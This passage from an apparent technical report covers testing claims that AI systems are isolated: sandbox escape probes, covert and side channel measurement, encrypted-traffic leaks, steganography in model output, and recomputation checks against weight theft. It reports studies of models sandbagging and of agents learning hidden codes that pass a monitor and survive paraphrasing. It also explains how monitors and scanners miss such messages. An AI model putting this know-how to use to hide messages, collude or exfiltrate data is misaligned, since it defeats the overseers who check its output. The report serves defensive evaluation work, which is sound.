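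A more basic objection is that a model may not try its best. In Fokou's preliminary tests, three models refused to propose any of the harmful actions whether OpenParallax's protection was on or off, so an unprotected system appeared exactly as safe as a protected one. Fokou concluded that the refusals were hiding the difference and replaced the models with a program that submitted the harmful actions directly. With the protection off, every action went through, which confirmed that the new test could detect a missing control.

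The model provider's safety filters may also interfere with the test. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiments, such filters affected 98 runs and ended 73 of them, although the tasks came from an ordinary programming benchmark. A tester who asks a commercial model to attack a sandbox could easily trigger one. The run would then end without an escape but provide no evidence about the boundary. Anthropic's partners avoid part of this problem because the models they use have reduced safeguards.

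Sandbagging, in which a model appears to cooperate but holds back, is harder to deal with. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as models become more capable. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than in ordinary use.

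Suspicion of this kind differs from deliberate underperformance. It also matters less for Anthropic's procedure than for a covert test, because the partner openly tells the model to try to escape. The tester needs to know how hard the model tried, and suspicion of a test is only one possible reason for weak effort.

Scripted probes avoid this objection because they don't need the model to cooperate. A script tries to open a connection whenever it is run, and its author can read every line of it. A tester should rely on scripts for known routes and use the model to search for others. If the model finds a way out, the tester can turn that route into a new scripted probe, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no route exists.

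The tester can strengthen that evidence a little by hiding some known faults in a copy of the sandbox and counting how many the model reports. If the model misses most of them, it is either bad at this kind of testing or unwilling to do it. Either way, its failure to escape is weak evidence that the boundary holds. If it reports all of them, it can detect such faults and was willing to report these, but it may still have recognised the planted faults as a test and kept quiet about a real one.

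## Measuring covert and side channels

To find covert channels, evaluators list everything that programs inside and outside the boundary share. They then remove or separate what they can and measure how fast information could pass through the rest. Quick startup probes do not test for these channels.

### Listing what is shared

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) introduced a systematic way to make this list. The evaluator draws a table with a row for each operation a program can perform and a column for each attribute of a shared resource. An R in a cell means the operation can reveal something about the attribute, and an M means the operation can modify it. One resource may need several columns. For example, the University of Texas lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* list a file's existence, size and security level separately. This is useful because a program that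 isn't allowed to open a file can sometimes still find out whether the file exists.

Suppose an agent's sandbox shares a host machine with another customer's sandbox and installs software from a package mirror on a second machine. A monitoring program on a third machine reads the mirror's request log and publishes a status page.

| Operation | Request log | Free disk space | Processor load | Status page |
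|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs a package | M | M | M | |
| Agent saves a file | | M | M | |
| Neighbour starts a job | | R, M | R, M | |
| Monitoring program updates the page | R | | | M |
| Member of the public views the page | | | | R |

The public cannot read the request log directly, but the monitoring program reads it and posts a summary of it on a public page. The evaluator therefore adds an R for the log to the last row. This step applies the chain rule from the network analysis to attributes instead of machines, and the evaluator repeats it until it adds no new entries.

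The next step is to examine every column in which the agent has an M and someone outside the sandbox has an R. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, gives four possible verdicts: the rules authorise the flow, the flow carries nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same program, or there is a potential channel. In the example, the log, the disk space and the processor load are potential channels.

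A potential channel is real only if a sender and a receiver could use it. If each sandbox has a fixed share of the disk, the agent's files don't affect the neighbour's free space, and the evaluator can cross out that column. If the status page shows only the number of requests per day, the log is still a channel, but a slow one. An agent that could produce any of a thousand different totals could send about 10 bits a day, which would use up the whole tolerance for the 128-bit key in the earlier example.

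The list can only be as complete as the evaluator's knowledge of the system. Gligor describes two analyses of Xenix, a version of Unix, one based on the reference manuals and the other on the source code. The analysis based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A cloud customer usually has only the equivalent of the manuals, so the customer's table will probably have gaps that the provider could fill. NIST also says that developers are in the best position to identify where covert channels might arise.

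Automated tools tend to make the opposite mistake and report flows that are not covert channels, so somebody has to check their results by hand. According to Gligor, a tool that traced information in one secure system reported 68 flows that it could not show to be legal, but only 14 of these caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

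Kemmerer presents the method as a way to find both storage and timing channels, whereas according to the Texas notes it does not work for timing channels. The table can at least point to a possible timing channel if the evaluator includes the processor as a shared resource. But it does not show whether the effect on timing is large enough to notice, so the evaluator has to measure that effect.

### How much a channel can carry

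Information theory measures a leak by how much an observation reduces the observer's uncertainty. Suppose a secret *X* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which means that an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the output *Y* always reveals the secret, it carries one bit of information about *X*. If *Y* has nothing to do with *X*, it carries none. Mutual information also covers the cases in between:

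*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The sum runs over every combination of a secret *x* and an output *y*. *p*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that the two occur together, and *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) is what that chance would be if they were unrelated. If the secret and the output are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that a sender could achieve by choosing those frequencies.

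The binary symmetric channel is a simple example with noise. The sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads it with probability *e*, whichever it was. The capacity in bits per use is

*C* = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

For an error rate of 0.11, the second and third terms are about −0.35 and −0.15, which leaves half a bit per use. If the sender can use the channel ten times a second, it can reliably send about 5 bits a second by adding redundancy that lets the receiver correct the errors. A high error rate is reassuring only if it is close to 0.5, where the capacity is zero because the receiver's readings are no better than guesses. At 0.89 the capacity is half a bit again, because a receiver who knows that most readings are wrong can reverse them.

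To turn bits per use into bits per second, the evaluator needs to know how long each use takes. In one of Gligor's examples from Xenix, setting a signal took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading it took 12.1, and switching between the two programs took another 6. That makes 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits a second. Other programs running at the same time can reduce the rate of such a channel by up to about 75 percent. Gligor still tells evaluators to ignore this noise, because the machine will not always be busy.

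Gligor also recommends considering channels together, although the official rules of the time did not require it. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits a second would each be under a limit of 1 bit a second, but a sender that used them all at once could send 18 bits a second.

The importance of a given rate depends on the size of what could leak:

| Rate (bits per second) | A 256-bit key | One terabyte of model weights |
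|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years |
| 5 | 51 seconds | 51,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |

### Official limits on the rate

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book and first published in 1983, sets rate thresholds for covert channels. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a rate above 100 bits a second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Under the same guideline, channels below 1 bit a second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

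Gligor's summary of these rules adds that developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits a second wherever possible. The guideline uses that figure only as the threshold for keeping records. A reviewer who sees "0.1 bits a second, according to the Orange Book" should check whether the developer means the threshold for eliminating channels or the one for keeping records.

Gligor acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bits a second, and gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits a second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, which Gligor considers negligible. In the other, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in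 less than 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second.

Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang pointed out in the 1990s that a low rate does not protect a short message. Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel that works briefly and then closes for good has zero capacity, even if it has already delivered a whole key. At 0.1 bits a second, the Orange Book's lower threshold, the 128-bit key in this report's earlier exercise could leak in about 21 minutes. The hypothetical claim in that exercise allowed one bit every 3.4 hours, which is about 1,200 times slower.

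Current US guidance lets each organisation set its own limit on the rate of covert channels. Control SC-31 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to look for potential covert channels (storage, timing or both, as it chooses) and estimate their maximum rate. Optional enhancements call for testing some of the channels to see which ones a program could exploit, reducing the maximum rate to a value the organisation sets, and measuring the rate in the system's operating environment. Measuring it there is particularly useful because NIST warns that the rate may differ significantly from the rate in a laboratory.

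NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. CSF Tools' *SC-31* page shows that this control is in none of them, and NIST added no control on covert channels in its August 2025 update. An organisation can therefore meet even the high baseline without any covert channel analysis. A reviewer who wants one has to ask for it, and should also ask what rate limit the organisation chose and why.

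### Comparing two secrets

An estimate based on the design may miss some of what the running system leaks. A tester can check by running the same task many times, with secret A in half of the runs and secret B in the other half, and keeping everything else the same. An observer outside the boundary records anything that should not depend on the secret, such as response times, packet sizes or the speed of a neighbouring program. If the two sets of records differ by more than chance would explain, information about the secret is getting out.

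The simplest comparison is a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m* is the average for each secret, *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and *n* is the number of runs. Suppose a response takes 50.4 milliseconds on average with one secret and 50.0 with the other, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. With 1,000 runs of each, *t* is about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in forty. With 10,000 runs of each, the same difference gives a *t* of about 7.1, which chance would almost never produce, so the extra runs make the evidence for a leak much stronger even though the leak is the same size.

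A t-test compares only averages, so it can miss a leak that doesn't change the average. Suppose a system is equally likely to use secret A or secret B. Its response always takes 50 milliseconds with A, but takes either 40 or 60 with B, equally often. The averages are identical, but a single response time reveals which secret was used. The mutual information between the secret and the response time is one bit, so a test based on mutual information would detect this leak.

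That test needs a baseline, because random variation makes the estimated mutual information slightly positive even when nothing leaks. To get one, the tester can shuffle the labels A and B among the recorded runs, which breaks any link between label and result, and recalculate the mutual information. Repeating this 999 times gives 999 values produced by chance alone. If the true labels give a higher value than all of them, the probability of such a result without a leak is at most 1 in 1,000.

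Comparing many features of the traffic can produce false alarms by chance. A tester who compares 40 features, each at the usual 5 percent level, should expect two false alarms even if nothing leaks. The tester can use a stricter level, such as 0.125 percent for each feature, and check any apparent leak with fresh runs. Poor test design can also cause false alarms. If all the A runs took place in the morning and all the B runs in the afternoon, the test may only have detected a busier network. Running A and B in random order prevents this. The tester can also compare two groups of runs that used the same secret. If such groups often differ, the test is faulty.

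When a test misses a leak, its result looks the same as if there were no leak. A common cause is too few runs. For a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference of 0.4 milliseconds at the 5 percent level, the tester needs about 2,600 runs with each secret, and four times as many if the difference is half as large. A test that looks only at single measurements may also miss a leak in the order of events. If A and B are the same length, the test cannot show whether the length of a secret leaks. The tester can catch some of these problems with a positive control, which means adding a tiny delay of known size to the B runs and checking whether the test detects it.

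If the boundary contains an agent, the tester should replace it with a fixed script that handles the secret the same way every time, because an agent's behaviour can vary enough between runs to hide a small leak. But a script that doesn't try to send the secret tests only for side channels. To support a limit on covert channels, the tester has to measure how much information a cooperating sender could transmit.

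### Timing channels on seL4

In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured timing channels on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its formal proof rules out covert storage channels but not timing channels. They collected about 2,000 hours of observations on six processors over a year.

Their main test concerned the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Programs that take turns on the same processor core share its cache, so one program can affect how quickly another runs. The researchers varied the sending program's use of the cache and recorded how much work the receiving program completed. They used these records to build a channel matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each input, and calculated the channel's capacity from it. On Samsung's Exynos4412 processor, each observation carried about 7 bits, or roughly 2,400 bits a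 second at 333 observations a second.

They then tried two defences. Instruction-based scheduling switches between programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that the receiver cannot use the switches as a clock. Cache colouring gives each program its own part of the cache. The measured rates, in bits per second, were:

| Processor and year of release | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
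|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 (2011) | 2,100 | Not reported | 12 |
| Exynos4412 (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both defences worked much better on the simpler processors. On the Exynos4412, scheduling left about a sixth of the original rate. An addition to cache colouring lowered the rate there only from 27 to 25 bits a second, and at 25 bits a second a 1,024-bit key could in theory leak in about 41 seconds. These rates do not apply to the servers that run AI systems today, but the differences between processors show that a developer cannot assume a result measured on one machine will hold on another.

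The 27 bits a second that remained after colouring were not visible in a plot of the data. To find out whether chance could explain them, Cock and colleagues applied the principle of a shuffled-label test. They pooled the outputs for all inputs and drew 1,000 artificial data sets in which no channel existed. The highest apparent rate among these was 15 bits a second, so 27 was strong evidence of a real channel. On the E6550, scheduling left an apparent 9.5 bits a second, but the highest rate from the artificial data was 11. That result is inconclusive, so a developer could not cite it as evidence that the channel was closed.

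Slower channels take more data to detect. Cock and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 32,000 observations per input to detect a channel of 10 bits a second on the Exynos4412, and the data behind the figure of 27 already represented about 200 hours. Even their most sensitive test could not have confirmed a limit as low as one bit every 3.4 hours. A developer who wants to claim such a limit would do better to run the exercise on a dedicated machine, so that there are no neighbouring programs to receive a signal.

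The researchers also measured how well an observer on a network could tell, from a server's response time, which of two encrypted messages the server had received. The server used a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a known timing flaw. From an adjacent machine, the best possible guess was right almost every time. From Oregon, 12,000 kilometres from the server in Sydney, it was still right about 63 percent of the time after a single response, compared with 50 percent by chance. Network noise delays an observer but does not reliably stop one, because the observer can collect more responses. With 101 independent responses to the same message, the majority guess would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

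With OpenSSL's own fix, the accuracy from the adjacent machine fell to 62 percent and processor time rose by about 10 percent. Cock and colleagues instead held back each response until a set moment, which reduced the accuracy to 57 percent and increased processor time by only 1.7 percent. However, with this defence, a server handling one message at a time began to lose messages at 1,400 a second, compared with 3,000 without it.

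Researchers have not yet replaced such measurements with proofs. The follow-up paper *Time Protection* (2018) describes memory isolation as a solved problem, but not isolation in time. Sison was still working on the obstacles to a proof that would cover timing in June 2026 (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*).

### What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

Most services send a language model's answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the size and timing of the encrypted packets can reveal a lot about the conversation. Each piece is often a single token (a word or part of a word), so packet sizes follow token lengths. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that an observer on the network could use timing to predict the topic of a conversation and, in more restricted settings, the exact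 message the user had sent.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models for a leak of this kind. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to recognise the money-laundering conversations from only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

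The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. It averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 50 percent. The best classifier scored more than 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models, and 71 percent for the model that leaked least.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find at least 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, on a network where only one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. They advise readers to interpret this conservatively, and the sample size is one reason to do so. Even if they had tested a classifier on all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence.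 At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms on average, compared with only 0.2 correct flags at a recall of 20 percent, so about 93 percent of flags would be wrong.

The study is therefore strong evidence that packet sizes and timing reveal the topic, but weaker evidence that an observer could pick out rare conversations on a busy network. An observer might do better than the researchers, because more training data improved the classifiers and an observer could combine several conversations by the same person.

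A measure in bits would understate the potential harm of this leak. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, even a perfect observer learns only about 0.0015 bits per conversation on average, because almost none are on the topic. But a person whose conversation the observer correctly flags could face serious consequences. For leaks like this, a reviewer should ask for precision and recall as well as a rate in bits.

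McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model for which the defences worked unusually poorly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

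For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it uses much more bandwidth and delays the answer. They judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. The drop of less than five points isn't enough to establish this, since the practical risk also depends on how rare the topic is.

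The researchers told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. All the published measurements predate these fixes, so a reviewer cannot use them to judge a current service. A tester can get current figures by sending questions on two topics, recording the encrypted traffic and comparing the two sets.

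These figures also cover only accidental leaks. If an isolation claim is meant to cover a model that may try to send a message, the tester also has to treat packet sizes as a potential covert channel, because the model chooses the words that determine them. The claim should then list anyone who can watch the network as a possible receiver, even if they can't decrypt the answers.

### Machines without a network connection

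An air-gapped machine has no network connection, but it still gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and its power use varies with its work. Cock and colleagues refer to documented cases of unexpected information leaks from as early as the 1940s. Software can influence some of these emissions, so they can serve as covert channels as well as side channels. The possible data rate depends on the equipment, distance and background noise, and the receiver usually has to be nearby. Operators can reduce the risk with shielding and distance, and by keeping phones and other devices with microphones, cameras or radios out of the room. A claim about an air-gapped machine should therefore state how close a receiver may be and which devices may enter the room, and the tester should take measurements where the machine stands.

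## Looking for hidden messages in permitted output

Even if an operator closes every other route out of a system, the system's answers still have to reach its users. Probes and timing tests will not detect a message hidden in those answers. A reviewer can look for signs of a hidden message or limit how much the answers could hide. Both are worth doing, but researchers identified a basic weakness in looking for hidden messages long before today's language models existed.

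### A warden who reads everything

The standard description of the problem dates from 1983. Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden lets them exchange messages but reads every one, and will punish them if he suspects a secret message. Encrypted text would give them away because the warden couldn't read it, so they need a letter that looks ordinary but carries a second message. For an AI system, the sender could be the model or someone who has tampered with its server. The receiver could be anyone outside who sees the output, and the warden is whoever or whatever monitors that output.

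Simmons studied messages that carry an authentication code, which proves who sent them. According to his summary in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can give up some of the code's protection against forgery to send a hidden message without affecting the visible one. Detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the code.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, measured how much evidence the warden has. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a message *x* when the sender hides nothing, and *q*(*x*) its probability when the sender hides something. The relative entropy between the two is

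*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

*D* is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. Suppose an assistant normally opens half of its answers with a greeting, and hiding messages raises this share to 60 percent. *D* is then about 0.029 bits per answer, so the warden can learn almost nothing from a single answer. Over 100 independent answers, *D* adds up to 2.9 bits. A warden who accuses the sender at 59 or more greetings would wrongly accuse an innocent sender about 4 percent of the time and catch a guilty one about 62 percent of the time. With 500 answers and a threshold of 270 greetings, the false alarm rate would still be about 4 percent, but the warden would catch a guilty sender 99.7 percent of the time.

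If *D* is zero, examining more answers doesn't help. Any detector amounts to a list of outputs that it will flag. When every output is equally likely with and without a hidden message, an output on that list is just as likely to appear in either case. A detector that flags 5 percent of outputs without a hidden message will therefore flag 5 percent of outputs with one, which is no better than flagging outputs at random.

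Cachin warned that the measure depends on an accurate description of ordinary output. If ordinary traffic were random bits, an encrypted message would count as perfectly hidden, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### What a proof of secrecy assumes

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that two parties who share a secret key can hide messages so well that no warden with realistic computing power can detect them noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and cryptographers widely believe they do.

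The remaining assumptions concern the ordinary messages. At each step, every possible continuation must have a probability below one half, so that the sender has some freedom of choice. The sender must also be able to sample what would ordinarily come next, independently and as often as needed. Hopper and colleagues called this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, because a person may not be able to write many independent versions of the same email. In the 2009 journal version, they showed that secure steganography is impossible without the ability to sample.

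A language model comes much closer to meeting this last assumption than a person does, since it can produce fresh continuations of the same text on demand. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss the theorem as unrealistic for AI systems. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) notes that most methods that generate text require both parties to have full access to the same model, and that hosted models don't always give the same probabilities for the same prompt, which makes the message harder to recover. These practical obstacles will hinder some receivers, but they don't limit what could leak.

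### What language models have managed

A model can hide a message it already has much more easily than it can hide a chain of reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared the two by prompting models, by rewarding them for success and by training them on worked examples. A second model rated how suspicious each text looked. With rewards, a model learned to hide values it was given almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it had to work out the values as it wrote, its accuracy was still 69 percent after 760 steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With worked examples, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hidden messages, and some models never learned it within the training limits the researchers set.

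The exception was a puzzle whose answers contain many arbitrary choices, where GPT-5.5 reasoned covertly after seeing only instructions and examples. It solved 92 percent of the hidden problems, compared with 46 percent when it could not write down any steps. None of the other eight models tested this way succeeded. Schulz and colleagues also reproduced the largely negative result on hidden reasoning from *Early signs of steganographic capabilities in frontier LLMs* (2025). That earlier study did find that leading models could pass hidden messages.

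Models have difficulty with hidden reasoning, which helps people who read a model's reasoning to find out what it is planning. This difficulty does little to support an isolation claim, because leaking a password only requires a model to pass on information it already has. These experiments measure what models can learn to do when deliberately taught, not how often they would do it unprompted.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the unprompted case. In a simulated security incident, one agent knew which of four connections was malicious and had been told to keep this secret. It wrote updates about a public report for a second agent, which had to choose a connection to block. A monitor screened each update. Nobody gave the agents a code, but after each round both learned whether the choice had been right, and they scored as a team when it was.

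After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents identified the connection in 98.8 percent of the final checks, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The monitor had approved every final update. A receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds was right only 26.2 percent of the time when given the same updates. When the researchers substituted an update written for a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 checks, which is strong evidence that the wording conveyed the secret.

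Results varied greatly between models. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the sender, accuracy was 96.2 percent, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it stayed near chance. Claude Opus 5 established a channel in three games out of ten, and the monitor blocked 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's final updates. A reviewer should therefore not assume that one model's result holds for another.

The experiment also gave the agents a reason to leak and feedback on when they had succeeded. An operator can remove both, or clear the receiving agent's memory between messages. Shortening the memory is not enough, since the receiver still got 95.6 percent right when it could see only the last eight rounds.

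### What a clean scan of the text can show

If a reviewer asks another model to extract any hidden message and it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the text contains none. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show why in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They had three models write 7,200 texts with hidden messages, then tested separately whether a model and a fixed program could recover each message. In 168 texts, the program found a message that the model had missed.

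The program also missed 706 texts in which the message appeared in a form that the instructions hadn't specified. The researchers found these only after adding new search procedures. In one group of 400 texts, the original program found no encoding of the kind it was looking for, but Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 331 of its own messages. The new procedures found nothing in 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages, so the matches were probably not coincidences.

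Statistical detectors have similar problems. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a classifier trained on short sequences of characters did no better than chance at separating honest messages from ones that leaked private information. Another monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent but flagged 14 percent of honest messages. The researchers had set its threshold on a filtered sample of 393 rounds and then applied it to all 1,024. They also included a positive control, a detector that was given the code. If this control finds a leak that the ordinary detectors miss, the messages did contain hidden information.

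A detector also needs examples of honest output to compare with. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because you have to be able to recognise dishonest examples before you can collect ones known to be honest. Odd wording doesn't prove that there is a hidden message, since it can be a harmless result of training.

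Examining a model's internal activity may reveal more than reading its text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes five open models trained to hide 32-bit messages. Their average benchmark scores fell by only 0.8 to 6.4 percent, which an ordinary performance test could easily miss, but probes of their internal activity clearly distinguished them from the originals. To use such probes, a reviewer would need the model's weights and an unmodified copy for comparison, which a customer of a hosted service rarely has.

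A clean scan can support a statement such as "this tool, which found 57 of 60 planted messages of these three kinds, found none in these outputs". Scanning is useful against crude methods and careless senders, but it can't show that the output contained no hidden message, because the sender may use a method that the tool wasn't designed to detect or one that leaves no statistical trace.

### How much the answers could hide

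A reviewer who can't rule out a hidden message can still calculate its maximum size. The sender can hide information only in choices between acceptable alternatives. For example, a choice between two equally suitable words can carry one bit. A system that produces a million tokens a day, with one bit of free choice in each, can therefore hide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, a day.

This limit holds for any method the sender uses, but only if something restricts the sender to acceptable choices. Otherwise, a sender who doesn't care how the text looks could pick any token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, each would carry up to 16.6 bits. The limit also doesn't cover information sent through the timing of the answers, which must be measured separately.

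Leaking a terabyte of model weights at 125 kilobytes a day would take about 22,000 years, but a 128-bit key would fit into 128 tokens, fewer than a typical answer contains.

### Recomputing answers from a recorded seed

The operator can shrink this freedom by checking the random choices that produced the text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server draws one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. If the operator records the seed, a trusted second server can repeat the calculation and work out which token should have come next. If a tampered server chose a different token to carry a message, the two tokens would not match.

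Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed this into a defence against weight theft. The check takes less computing time than generating the text, because the second server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The server can also check only a random sample of answers, provided the attacker can't predict which ones it will choose.

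Honest servers sometimes produce mismatches too. Tiny rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are almost tied, and in the researchers' experiments about 2 percent of tokens were ambiguous in this way. If a share *a* of the tokens is ambiguous and each of these has *k* acceptable values, the hidden message is limited to roughly

*a* log₂ *k* bits per token.

With *a* = 0.02 and *k* = 2, this is 0.02 bits per token, so a million tokens could hide about 2.5 kilobytes instead of 125.

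This bound assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the tampered server has no time to search many alternative answers. It also treats ambiguous tokens as independent, although Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them. Another of their bounds is tighter still in principle, but it requires the server to commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next one. Their most general bound holds even if both sender and receiver know the seed. It is the sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the number of tokens the check would accept.

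The researchers tested this last approach on four open models with 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about the false alarm rate. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower.

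These figures also depend on conditions that the operator must meet. The second server and its code must be trustworthy, and nobody may be able to alter the log of prompts, answers and seeds. Every answer must correspond to a recorded prompt, and there must be no side channels.

A more important limitation for AI isolation is that recomputation checks the server but not the model. If the model itself tends to hide a message in its answers, an untampered second server will produce the same answers, and the check will find no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The agents that Dineen and colleagues studied would pass the check too, because nobody had tampered with their servers.

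Recomputation can detect other kinds of tampering. The companion paper *DiFR* (2025) reports that recomputation almost perfectly distinguished a model from a heavily compressed version within 300 tokens. This helps a reviewer confirm that the model in use is the one described in the claim.

### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine suspicious tokens from different answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) addressed this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. In their tests on four models, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless. Most honest mismatches involve near-ties, so they counted how often an answer contained a mismatch that was not a near-tie.

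Their method works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. It starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *r*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *r* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 1.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, these changes cancel out on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If 60 percent of the answers are suspicious, the score typically reaches 200 after about 20 answers.

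The researchers set the alarm threshold at a score of 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5 percent for an error in estimating *r* brings the total false alarm risk to at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server software resemble those used to estimate *r*.

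When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method detected every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could better avoid detection by deviating only at near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught such an attacker at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest mismatches on that system were more frequent and less confined to near-ties. The honest servers never set off an alarm, but the researchers resampled the 1,000 test sequences for each model from a limited set of answers, so the trials were not independent.

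At 0.030 bits per token, a service that produced a trillion tokens a day would take about nine months to leak a terabyte, but only about 4,300 tokens to leak a 128-bit key. Recomputation can therefore seriously hinder the theft of weights, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect small secrets.

### Rewriting, fixed formats and quotas

A second model can paraphrase each answer before it leaves, which removes some of the sender's control over the wording. When Dineen and colleagues paraphrased the final updates of pairs of agents that had already developed a code, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 percent. But three new pairs whose updates were paraphrased from the first round reached 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent. Agents can therefore learn to communicate through a paraphraser, and a test that adds one only after they have developed their code will make it look more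 effective than it is.

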